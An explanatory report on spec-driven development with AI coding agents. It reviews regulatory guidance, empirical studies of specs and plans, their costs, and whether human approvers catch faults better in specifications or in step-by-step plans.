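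Holloway and Graydon advise against adopting DO-178C alone in fields where software developers create their own requirements, because the standard assumes that other people have already handled the requirements. In spec-driven development, the agent that writes the code often drafts the requirements too. A team that copies only DO-178C's steps could have excellent evidence that its code matches a bad spec.

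### What regulators say about AI-written code

Official statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern AI inside a product, not ordinary code written by AI. EUROCAE (2025) held a consultation on ED-324, a standard for certifying aeronautical products that contain AI. RTCA's partner body expected to publish it at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026). NASA recommends that its projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications without a documented safety case, but this guidance also mainly concerns AI in systems and decisions.

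The rules on tools are more relevant to code that an agent writes. Under DO-178C, a company that wants to skip a check because a tool makes it unnecessary has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy. If people still verify everything the tool produces, the company doesn't have to qualify it. Peter Seres of the company Astra Labs writes in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (2025) that qualifying language models this way is "currently not feasible", so engineers would have to trace and review the output.

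Regulators may make this distinction more explicit. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, calls for a risk-based way to decide which AI tools need qualification. The paper mentions tools whose output someone verifies fully and independently. ELISA's overview also lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. For code generation, the US defence department's software site, Code.mil, puts assurance, trust and traceability ahead of speed and full automation.

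The FDA's questions and answers about its 2026 regulation don't mention AI-written code. A manufacturer that uses an agent must still meet the same requirements for inputs, verification and validation, and keep records that an inspector can read.

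## Does specifying first produce better software?

Aircraft makers have to specify their software first, whether or not this improves it, but other teams can choose. Most of the practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that specs made their agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate the effect of specs from that of models improving over the same months. One concluded that the greater reliability had "largely to do with models becoming so much better".

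Even the benefit of coding assistants varies widely from study to study. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites controlled studies with productivity gains of 20% to 56% on well-defined tasks, and a randomised trial in which experienced developers became 19% slower. A team that adopts an agent and written specifications at the same time can't tell which of them caused a change in its results.

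### Comparing projects on GitHub

Hill's 2026 working paper, "Does spec-driven development reduce defects?", covers 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 119 open-source repositories, so it doesn't rely on one team's impressions. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identifies specification by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the description of the change. A link to a two-line bug report could count, and a developer could add the link after writing the code. A difference in defects between pull requests with and without these signs would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of approving specs before an agent starts work.

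Claudino and colleagues evaluated the documents themselves, scoring the specs, plans and task lists of 114 repositories from 0 to 3 on each of ten qualities. For "singular", a repository got 0 if its requirements frequently combined several demands in one statement, and 3 if they consistently stated one at a time. They derived EPIC, a framework of 40 practices, from the best documents. One practice is to give a speed limit together with the network size it applies to. A majority of the 15 practitioners they interviewed endorsed every practice.

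They then compared repositories by total score. The figures are medians. SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, reported the bugs and vulnerabilities.

| | Bottom third (18 points or fewer) | Middle third | Top third (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes as a share of commits | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
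| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Commits | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |

Across all the repositories, higher scores went with slightly fewer bugs per line, but the gap between the top and bottom thirds could easily be due to chance. The top third did clearly better than the bottom third on vulnerabilities, but there was no reliable trend across the whole range of scores. The share of bug fixes was almost the same in the bottom and middle thirds. Its correlation with the score was −0.21, so the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how the repositories rank on this measure (0.21² ≈ 0.04).

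All of these repositories used specs, so the study compares better specs with worse ones and doesn't show what happens without any. It also doesn't show that better specs caused the differences. The projects with the best specs had four times as many contributors, who could have reduced bugs by reviewing each other's code. Claudino and colleagues acknowledge that larger projects may put more work into their specs, and they didn't adjust for size or other differences between projects. SonarQube also scanned all the current code, including any written before the specs.

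The bug-fix measure can also mislead because it depends on how many other commits a project makes. It is the share of commits whose message begins with a word such as "fix" or "hotfix". If two projects each fix 20 bugs, but one makes 80 other commits and the other makes 150, their shares are 20% and 11.8%, almost exactly the gap in the table.

Similar comparisons of test-driven development, an older way of specifying first, have been less encouraging. Borle, Feghhi and colleagues compared Java projects on GitHub that appeared to use it with projects that didn't and found very few significant differences. Other differences between projects can hide a benefit or create the appearance of one, so this result doesn't show that writing tests first is useless.

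### Experiments with agents alone

Giving an agent the same task with and without a spec removes most of these problems. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) did this with 32 feature requests for five open-source projects. In half the runs, the agent wrote a spec, a plan and a task list before the code, and in the rest it started coding immediately. The study also tested each version with extra steps that searched the existing code beforehand and checked the agent's work afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 then rated the results from 1 to 5.

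| | Without the additional steps | With the additional steps |
|---|---|---|
| Code immediately | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Documents first | 3.51 | 3.66 |

The documents alone raised the average by only 0.05 points. Scores rose in three projects and fell in two. Taghavi and Bhavani's main result, a gain of 0.15, comes from adding the search and checks to a workflow that already had documents.

Human reviewers didn't confirm even that gain. They compared the two document-first versions for six tasks without knowing which was which. Of their 60 votes, 33 were ties, 19 favoured the version without the additional steps and eight the version with them. The researchers also report that the additional steps raised the success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, from 56.5% to 58.2%, but neither version in that test wrote documents first.

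*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang et al., 2026) found a clearer benefit in a more unusual situation. Agents had to rebuild 200 command-line programs using each program's documentation and a copy they could run but whose code they couldn't read. An agent usually alternates between trying out the program and writing code. In SpecFirst, one agent explores the program and writes a spec of what it does, then a second agent builds from that spec.

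| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, spec first | Cost per program, one agent | Cost per program, spec first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 | $3.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 | $3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 | $5.85 |

One of the programs, gomplate, fills in text templates and has a large library of functions. Working without a spec, GPT-5.5 read the full list of function groups early on, never mentioned six of them again, and left them out of its program. This caused 126 tests to fail. A written spec keeps such a list in front of the agent while it codes.

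The spec-first version also did more work, which could explain some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues reply that the single agents weren't short of time, since they typically stopped on their own after using 2% to 18% of the allowed steps. But a single agent made to explore for longer might also have improved without writing a spec, and the experiment didn't test this.

The choice of model mattered more than the spec. GPT-5.5 without a spec passed many more tests than Qwen3.5 with one, and cost less. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the effect of a spec may differ for newer ones.

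Neither experiment tests human approval. Taghavi and Bhavani had their system approve every plan automatically, and SpecFirst has no approver. SpecFirst's agent can also find the right answer by running the original program, which is impossible for a new product. This makes SpecFirst closer to replacing an old system than to deciding what a new one should do.

The failures in SpecFirst give some idea of how much an approver could have helped. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests. In 26, the spec was right but the code was wrong. In 20, the spec was incomplete, wrong or too vague. The other four failures came from the test environment. Even a perfect approver could have prevented only the 20 failures caused by the spec, and would have needed to know the original program very well.

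### A small trial with human reviewers

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes the pilot study that comes closest to a trial with human approvers. Five developers each reviewed two AI-written banking services. They had an approved specification and design for one service, but only a list of the functions it offered for the other. They couldn't run the code or use an AI assistant.

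| | With the approved documents | With the code only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known faults found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings linked to a stated requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Average time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reviewers were more confident with the approved documents but found no more faults, which is a little worrying. The documents did let them identify which requirement a fault violated, and that is useful in an audit. The other reviews inevitably scored 0% on this measure because they had no requirements to cite.

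All five people took longer with the documents, but even this difference is uncertain with so few people. If the documents had no effect on time, there would still be about a 6% chance, or 2 × (1/2)⁵, that all five would change in the same direction.

This trial tests how an approved spec affects later code review. It doesn't test approval, because somebody had approved the documents before the reviewers received them.

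In one of the same study's coding experiments, two strong models succeeded on small, single-function tasks 59% of the time when they wrote the code directly and 92% when they wrote a spec first. In a control condition, where they only reasoned about unusual cases before coding and wrote no spec, they succeeded 95% of the time. On these tasks, thinking before coding seems to explain the whole gain from writing a spec.

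A spec may matter more on harder work. On a banking service with 20 rules, a weaker model's pass rate rose from 23.8% to 45% when it wrote a spec and then implemented it in a separate step. Asking for both in a single prompt gave no improvement. The sample was only four, and the two-step version gave the model a second pass, which may have helped by itself. A strong model gained only about two percentage points from specifying first. InfoQ recommends specs mainly for hard tasks with many constraints and a model that makes mistakes. If that is right, fewer tasks should benefit as models improve, at least in terms of the agent's own performance.

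### What specifying first costs

The drawbacks of specifying first are easier to see than the benefits. Agarwal and colleagues quote a Reddit post from a team that had used spec-driven development for months and compared it with direct prompting. The spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and took about twice as long. The team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." A modest improvement would be hard to detect in one team's ordinary work, so this isn't strong evidence against one.

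Specifying first also took more time and money in the experiments. In Taghavi and Bhavani's completed runs, the agent took an average of about 14 minutes when it coded immediately and 24 minutes when it wrote documents first, though the document-first runs had a higher time limit. SpecFirst raised the cost of model use by 48% to 130%. None of these figures includes the approver's time, which was by far the largest share of the time spent on Eberhardt's go-kart app.

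Practitioners who reported savings attributed them to avoiding rework. Suppose writing and approving a spec adds two hours, and rebuilding a faulty feature takes ten. Specs then save time overall only if they prevent a rebuild for more than one feature in five. That rate is plausible for a complicated billing system but not for a change to the colour of a button. Agarwal and colleagues also note that whoever pays for the tokens bears the cost of planning, while the people who later maintain the software benefit from the avoided rework.

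### Three explanations for a benefit

Suppose a developer writes a spec for cancelling hotel bookings, and the software turns out better than it would have without one. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The agent had better context. The spec told it that guests get a full refund until 48 hours before arrival.
- The developer thought first. While working on the spec, they realised that they hadn't decided whether the hotel's time zone or the guest's applies. They could then have told the agent in an ordinary chat message.
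- The approval caught an error. The draft said 24 hours, and the hotel manager corrected it before the agent wrote any code.

What a team should do depends on which of these matters most. If context matters most, the team could keep good background documents for the agent and perhaps drop the approval gate. If the developer's thinking matters most, a spec that an agent drafts and nobody reads is nearly worthless, however detailed. If approval matters most, the team should make sure the hotel manager has time to read the draft.

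Agarwal and colleagues suggest that writing a spec may help more by making the developer think than by giving the agent a text to work from. If so, any practice that makes people plan before they delegate should also help, including the plan modes in Cursor and Claude Code. They cite practitioners who found that drafting a spec clarified what they wanted, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how much the software improved as a result.

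SpecFirst supports the explanation based on context, since no person was involved. But part of the benefit attributed to context may come from the agent's own reasoning, as it apparently did on the small tasks in the InfoQ study. As for approval, the inspection experiments of the 1990s show that people can catch some errors in a specification, but not how much this improves what an agent builds.

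### How to separate them

To test their explanation, Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups, called arms. In one, the agent receives a written spec. In another, somebody writes a spec but the agent never sees it. The last has no spec. All three use the same tasks. A fourth arm would be needed to test approval:

| Arm | Does the developer work out a spec? | Does the agent receive it? | Does another person approve it first? |
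|---|---|---|---|
| No spec | No | No | No |
| Spec withheld | Yes | No | No |
| Spec given | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spec approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each arm differs from the one above it in one way. Suppose the finished programs pass 50%, 62%, 70% and 73% of the tests, from top to bottom. Then the developer's thinking would add 12 percentage points, giving the agent the text would add 8, and approval would add 3.

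The arm in which the spec is withheld from the agent is the hardest to run properly. The developer still has to write a request for the agent, and working out a spec first will improve that request, which is part of the effect the experiment should measure. But the developer could copy the whole spec into the request, so the researchers would need to limit the request's length. If the agent helped draft the spec, it would also have to start a new session, because the earlier conversation would contain most of the text.

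The tests must be based on what the customer wants, not on the spec. If the draft spec says 24 hours and the researchers base their tests on it, software built after the hotel manager corrects the figure to 48 hours will fail those tests. The researchers also need to have each spec built several times, because agents produce different code from the same text and sometimes do less than it requires.

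The effect of approval could be measured with less work. When an approver accepts a draft unchanged, the agent receives the same text as it would have without approval, so approval can't have improved that build. Researchers could collect only the drafts that approvers changed and have an agent build the software several times from each version, before and after the changes. They would also have to count the unchanged drafts, since approval that greatly improves one spec in fifty has a small average effect. This design would miss any benefit from approvers stopping features that nobody needs, or reviewing the finished code better because they had read the spec.

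The approvers should work under their usual time pressure, because many people read only part of a spec. Approval also takes time they could spend in other ways, so another arm of the study could give the hotel manager the same number of minutes to try the finished software and ask for corrections. If that worked as well as approving the spec, the team could let the agent build first, at least for features where a mistake does no harm before somebody notices it.

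## Is a specification easier to approve well than a step-by-step plan?

An approver with only ten minutes may have to choose between reading the specification and reading the plan, which lists the steps the agent intends to take. The better choice is the one where they would catch more of the important faults.

### What approving well means

Someone approves well if they reject documents that would lead to unwanted software, accept the others, and spend a reasonable amount of time. Three measures cover this:

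- Miss rate = flawed documents accepted / flawed documents reviewed
- False-rejection rate = sound documents rejected / sound documents reviewed
- Minutes per document

No single measure is enough to show how well someone approves documents, because a person who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, and a person who signs everything unread takes no time and never rejects a sound document.

How much time is reasonable depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose one document in five is flawed, a missed flaw costs 600 minutes of rebuilding, and a false rejection costs 20 minutes of needless revision. An approver who reads for 5 minutes, misses 60% of the flawed documents and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones costs the team, per document,

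5 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 600 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 ≈ 78 minutes

An approver who reads for 30 minutes, misses 40% of flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of sound documents takes up about 80 minutes of the team's time per document, so the extra reading gains nothing. But if a missed flaw wastes 6,000 minutes, the total is about 512 minutes with this approver and 726 with the faster one, a saving of more than three hours per document.

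Specs are harder to score than plans because the same gap in a spec may be harmless with one agent and harmful with another. A plan usually leaves fewer choices open, so its approver relies less on the agent's judgement.

### The same feature in both documents

Here is the password-reset email as a short spec:

1. WHEN the server accepts a reset request for a confirmed address THE SYSTEM SHALL email a reset link to that address.
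2. WHEN 24 hours have passed since the server accepted the request THE SYSTEM SHALL expire the link.
3. WHEN a user opens a valid link and enters a new password THE SYSTEM SHALL replace the old password.

And here it is as a plan:

1. Add a reset_token column to the users table. Drop the table and create it again with the new column.
2. Install the quickmailer package and use it to send the email.
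3. Put the user's email address and the token in each link.
4. Set TOKEN_LIFETIME to 86400 and reject older tokens.

The example contains four planted faults.

| Fault | Does the spec expose it? | Does the plan expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Links last 24 hours instead of 30 minutes | Yes, to anyone who knows the intended limit | Yes, but only to someone who also recognises 86,400 seconds as a day |
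| Links reveal who has an account | No | Yes, to someone who knows that links end up in server logs and browser histories |
| The database change deletes every account | No | Yes, to a developer who knows what dropping a table does |
| The project gains a package it doesn't need | No | Yes, to someone who knows that the site already has a mail queue |

The plan exposes all four faults and the spec exposes one, but that result depends on the choice of faults. If nobody had thought about whether a reset should end the user's other sessions, a reader of the spec might notice, while a reader of the plan would probably be busy with tables and packages. The right-hand column also assumes a reader with technical knowledge. A customer-service manager could object to the 24 hours in the spec but would probably find no faults in the plan.

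### The case for approving specs

A spec lets people who can't program judge the result. These are often the people who know what the software is for, and they may be the only ones who know, for example, that a time limit should be 30 minutes.

The approval also stays valid if the method changes. If the team replaces its mail queue with an outside email service, the plan is out of date, but the three criteria still apply. Teams seem to treat plans as disposable anyway. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 GitHub repositories for plans in the folders that tools such as Cursor and Claude Code use, and found only 85. Of these, 78 appeared in a single commit, so nobody had revised them in the repository.

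Finally, someone can check the finished software against a spec. Checking it against a plan shows only that the agent carried out the steps, and an agent could carry out all four steps above perfectly and still build the wrong software. But Lahiri points out that specs written with tools like Spec Kit remain informal, so a computer can't check software against them until somebody turns them into tests or contracts.

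### The case for approving plans

In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, the agent reads the project, then writes a plan that maps the files involved, lists side effects, and includes a check for each step. Because the plan is based on the existing code, a developer can check it against that code. A step that edits a file the project doesn't have is plainly wrong, whereas a criterion in a specification can sound reasonable even if the project has no data to support it.

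Sometimes the order of the steps needs approval. Abubakar and colleagues found one plan for moving a project's automatic tests from one service to another. It requires proof that the new service works before the old one is switched off. If a spec included only "the tests run on the new service", the agent could switch off the old one first and leave the project without tests for a week.

Reviewing a plan may be a developer's only chance to notice a side effect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. An unneeded package could easily stay in a project for years if nobody questioned it before it was added.

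The evidence is mixed on whether plans are shorter than specifications, as they are reputed to be. The 85 plans averaged 876 words, almost exactly the median length of a Kiro requirements file and well below that of a Spec Kit spec. They ranged from 116 to 5,227 words, and a few very long ones probably pulled the average up. But 66 came from one repository, and one person contributed 64 of those, so the average mostly reflects one developer's habits. In Eberhardt's go-kart app, the planning documents were about eleven times as long as the spec.

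A plan is also hard to review without the spec beside it. The table breaks down the findings that the reviewing agent in Abdo and Brom's study considered serious enough to block approval. Each type of document had its own list of defects. (A finding can count under more than one defect.)

| Document | Reviews | Blocking findings | Most common defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec | 37 | 35 | Technical claims without proof (15), criteria that depend on opinion (11) |
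| Plan | 32 | 11 | Steps with no check (5), steps in an impossible order (3), criteria in the spec with no step (3) |
| Task list | 27 | 18 | Checks that can't run as written (9), tasks that leave a decision to the agent (5) |

A reviewer has to know the criteria to notice that a plan lacks a step for one of them. This may be one reason why reviewing a plan used about 147,000 tokens on average, compared with 59,000 for a spec. The lower number of blocking findings for plans doesn't show that plans were better, because the lists differed and the plans came from specs that the agent had already corrected.

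Kiro and Spec Kit use both a specification and a step-by-step plan, so their users have to decide how to divide their attention. Many of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only part of the spec, and a task list that comes after it probably gets even less attention.

### How well do people judge plans?

No published experiment seems to have had approvers look for the same faults in a spec and in a step-by-step plan, or to have measured how many planted faults developers find in a coding agent's plan. The closest studies of plan review used everyday errands and writing tasks.

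*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 crowd workers six plans that GPT-3.5 had written for tasks such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three plans were sound and three were flawed, by the researchers' standard. About half the participants couldn't edit the plans and only said whether they trusted each one to produce the correct outcome. Averaged over the tasks, 87% trusted the plan, whether it was flawed or sound. If trust counts as approval, the miss rate was 87% and the false-rejection rate was 13%, no better than accepting plans at random.

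The 87% miss rate slightly overstates the problem, because the flawed plan for the credit card still led to the correct result in at least 72% of cases. But a plan for exchanging currency always failed. It put two transactions in one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the agent skipped a transaction. Between 80% and 89% of participants trusted this plan, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit. The plan listed every transaction, so participants could spot the fault only by thinking through how the agent would execute the step.

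The other participants could edit the plans. This raised their mental effort and frustration, and it lowered the quality of the sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The success rate on the currency task rose from zero to only 10–13%. Developers reviewing plans for their own projects should do better than crowd workers reviewing plans for someone else's errands, and current models write better plans than GPT-3.5. Still, it is evidently hard to judge a plan that looks reasonable.

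Asking people about a plan's assumptions might help them catch its faults, but the results of one experiment are too contradictory to support a recommendation. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks, together with drafts that followed them. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Some participants first had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step, while others had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. The difference was clear against the group that imagined failures, but could have been chance against people with no prompt. After the analysis adjusted for differences between participants and tasks,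 the assumptions group appeared less accurate than the group with no prompt.

In a smaller set of interviews from the same study, of the 12 participants who received a plan and a draft, five went to the draft first, four went to the plan first, and three used the plan mainly for reference. This suggests that many people would rather look at a result than at the steps leading to it, although a draft is a finished result and a spec only describes one.

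These figures aren't directly comparable with the results of the 1990s inspection experiments, in which individual readers of specs often found about a quarter to a third of the faults. A miss rate is the share of faulty documents that a reader doesn't object to, not the share of faults the reader overlooks. A reader with a 25% chance of noticing each fault independently will object to a document with eight faults about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90), but to a document with one fault only 25% of the time. The same reader can therefore have a miss rate of 10% or 75%, depending on how many faults the documents contain.

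### The Aporia study

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to this question. Its study with programmers compared Claude Code's usual plan-based workflow with a system that asks about one decision at a time.

Aporia takes a goal and presents the programmer with yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The programmer can add a comment to an answer, and Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank. It also writes tests for each decision, which the agent runs while building the feature.

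Fourteen programmers took part, six of them professional engineers and the rest students. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, in varying order. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks extended a website for managing conference papers. One restricted who could see a paper's details, and the other listed suitable reviewers for a paper.

Afterwards, without looking at the code or the website, participants described the rules their software followed. The researchers compared these descriptions with the code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let anyone open the paper itself.

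| Measure | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Described rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Described rules that matched the code | 94% | 88% |
| Rules in the code that participants didn't mention | 1.71 | 2.57 |
| Mental demand | 2.50 | 2.43 |

Participants described 10 or 11 rules on average, so they held roughly one mistaken belief each when using Claude Code and one for every two people when using Aporia. The difference in mistaken beliefs was statistically significant, but the difference in unmentioned rules wasn't. After adjusting for the task and its order, the researchers estimate that Aporia reduced mismatches by 79%, with a plausible range of 45% to 92%. The reduction in the raw averages was smaller, at about 61%.

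With Aporia, participants also made about three times as many decisions. That figure is less certain because the researchers had to divide participants' messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand. They found no significant difference in workload, although 14 participants are too few to rule out a moderate one. Everyone had 25 minutes per task, so the study can't show which method saves time.

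Several participants noticed gaps in the Claude Code design only when they had to describe it. One said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

The study compares plans with decisions elicited from participants, so it doesn't directly compare plans with specs. Like acceptance criteria, entries in the Decision Bank state behaviour briefly and can be tested. But participants produced these entries by answering questions, which someone approving an agent's finished spec hasn't done. Nine participants said the questions raised points they hadn't considered. If the questions account for most of the benefit, a long spec that an agent writes alone might do no better than a plan. The Claude Code plans also contained design decisions, so they were partly specs themselves.

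The mismatch rate shows whether people knew what they had built. It isn't a miss rate either, because someone can know exactly what a rule does and still have chosen the wrong one. TiCoder's questions helped people choose correct programs, which offers some support for asking about one case at a time, but that study didn't involve plans.

Answering questions didn't guarantee careful thought. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. The same person added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the website had no data about either. A plan based on the code might have exposed the problem, because it would have needed a step to obtain that data.

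### Which document for which task and approver?

Without a direct comparison, any recommendation has to rest on what each document can show and on who can understand it.

| Task | Approver who knows the need but not the code | Approver who knows the code |
|---|---|---|
| New feature that people will use | Read the spec | Read the spec, then the plan's side effects |
| Change that deletes or rewrites stored data | Say what must survive, and have a developer approve the plan | Read the plan before the agent runs any step |
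| Small bug with an obvious right result | Confirm the expected behaviour | Read whichever document is shorter, or neither if a mistake would do little harm |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | Leave the approval to a developer | Read the plan |

For a new feature, a spec is probably easier to approve well than a step-by-step plan, because the most important faults concern what people want, and more people can spot those. This fits the preferences of the Aporia participants, many of whom wanted its questions when they were unsure what they wanted or when the task was critical, but preferred an ordinary agent for small edits or clear goals.

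When the task is to reorganise code, by contrast, the spec may be just the sentence "everything works as before", which is easy to approve but from which the approver learns almost nothing about the risks.

Reviewing the plan matters most when the agent will change stored data, because the data may already be damaged by the time anyone checks the result against the spec. It matters less if the team can undo the change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers don't have to catch every problem before approval. Rollback can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to every customer.

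These divisions are less rigid if the agent adapts the material to its reader, as *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes. The customer-service manager can't judge "drop the table and create it again", but would object to "this step deletes all 40,000 accounts". The agent may not realise that its step has this effect, so the number should come from running the step on a copy of the database and using an ordinary script to count the accounts before and after.
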